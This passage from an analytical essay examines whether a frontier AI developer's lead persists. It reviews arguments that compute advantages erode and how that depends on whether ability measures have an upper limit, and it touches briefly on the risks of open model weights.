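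In all these cases people lose access, or never get it, but the know-how survives. The developer can keep the model's parameters, data and training methods, and could bring the ability back whenever it chose. Rivals also know that the ability is possible. The know-how would disappear only if the parameters were lost and the people who could rebuild the model forgot how or left. That could happen to a single company, but it is very unlikely once several companies have similar models.

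An ability is of little use to users if the company withholds the model that has it. Withholding the model also slows the spread of its abilities, because nobody else can distil from it.

By contrast, no provider can change or retire published weights, which AISI lists as a benefit. The same property makes them dangerous if the model can do harm. People can copy the file, share it and run it on private machines that nobody monitors. A developer who regrets the release can stop offering the download but can't reach existing copies, so the ability stays available to anyone who has one. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this, since someone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

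### Why a lead in compute might not last

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, a company that spends far more than its rivals would end up with almost no advantage. They imagine two developers, one that keeps increasing its spending and one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run.

1. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations, and both train on the same kind of text.
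2. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. Both developers benefit, so the low-budget developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year.
3. The big spender also multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.
4. Loss follows a Chinchilla-type law, L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7. The low-budget developer's reducible loss therefore falls by 19% a year and the big spender's by 34%.

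These numbers give the following path:

| Years | Big spender's budget per run | Reducible loss, low budget | Reducible loss, big spender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The developer that spends more pulls ahead at first, but soon has hardly any reducible loss left to remove, while the other developer keeps catching up. The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With the flatter slope that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the gap would still peak, but after about ten years.

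People who only want to run a model catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year, in line with the falling price of a given level of ability. A model nine times larger corresponds to about 81 times the training compute, so these users gain on the frontier until they can afford to run the best model, though they can run it only if its developer makes it available.

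The argument depends on three assumptions. First, improvements in hardware and methods must reach everyone, so a company that keeps its best methods secret could hold its lead for longer. Second, both developers must keep training their models to predict the same kind of text, but reinforcement learning changes what the models are trained to do. Third, a small difference in loss must mean a small difference in ability.

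The last assumption is doubtful. The gap after 15 years, 0.034 nats, is larger than the estimated gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose MMLU scores differed by more than seven points. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that small differences could decide a contest in which each side looks for situations the other handles badly.

Their data on real models are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best models overall. But when they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

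### When the measure has no upper limit

A year later, members of the same group showed that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider two developers whose effective compute grows by a factor of a and a larger factor of b each year. They assume that a model's score never falls as compute grows, and prove two results:

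- If the measure has an upper limit, the gap between the developers always shrinks to zero, because both approach the same limit.
- If it has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. (This also requires the growth to be fairly regular.)

Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log(log C), where C is compute. If two developers' compute grows by factors of a and b each year, with b larger, the logarithms of their compute after t years are roughly t × log a and t × log b. On a measure that rises with log C, the gap between them is t × (log b − log a), which grows every year. On a measure that rises with log(log C), the gap stays constant because the ratio of log b to log a never changes, so log(log C) is the dividing line between measures on which the lead widens and those on which it doesn't.

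A percentage score has an upper limit, so the gap closes. Measures without one include the number of nines in a success rate (99% has two, 99.9% has three) and the length of task a model can complete. All of these can describe the same models. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a single failure ruins it, and failures are independent. In each period the low-budget model's failure rate per step falls tenfold and the frontier model's a hundredfold:

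| Period | Failure rate, low budget | Failure rate, frontier | Gap in success per step | Steps at 50% success, low budget | Steps at 50% success, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points | 14 | 138 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.5 points | 138 | 13,900 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.00005% | 0.05 points | 1,390 | 1.4 million |

By period 3 the two models perform almost equally well on a single step, but the frontier model can complete tasks a thousand times longer. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the numbers would differ, but the frontier model could still complete longer tasks.

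Fogelson and colleagues apply the same idea to METR's time horizons, with a low-budget model that follows the historical trend at about 55% of the frontier's speed. With their constants, ten years after GPT-4 the low-budget model would succeed on about 92% of four-hour tasks and the frontier model on about 99.9%, but the frontier model's time horizon would be about 200 times longer. They describe such results as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

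The right measure depends on what someone wants from the model. A programmer who checks the code every few hours cares about the success rate on tasks of that length and will eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep noticing the difference. The best chess programs may keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, which is all that most people need. Some dangerous abilities are probably similar. If the harm comes once a model can reliably guide a beginner through making a weapon, a stronger model elsewhere doesn't undo the spread of that ability.

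The "forever" in these results also assumes that the leader's spending keeps growing faster than everyone else's. In the example with $1,000 runs, the big spender's budget reached $200 billion after 15 years. If that budget stopped growing, the big spender would keep a fixed multiple of its rival's compute, and its lead would stay constant on a measure that rises with log C but still disappear on a percentage score.

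### Why a short lead may be enough

A lead can be valuable even if it is certain to disappear. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, even a small lead wins the whole contract. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't describe rewards of this kind, and that the gap may widen for years before it closes. A few months' access to the best closed models also gives defenders against hacking time to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available.

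This objection is most serious when applied to AI research itself, because a leading company can run more copies of a better model to speed up its own work. That could widen its lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 Ho thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If progress at the frontier became twice as fast, a four-month lag would cover as much progress as eight months does now. Rivals would have to speed up just to stay four months behind, and they would be working with older models.
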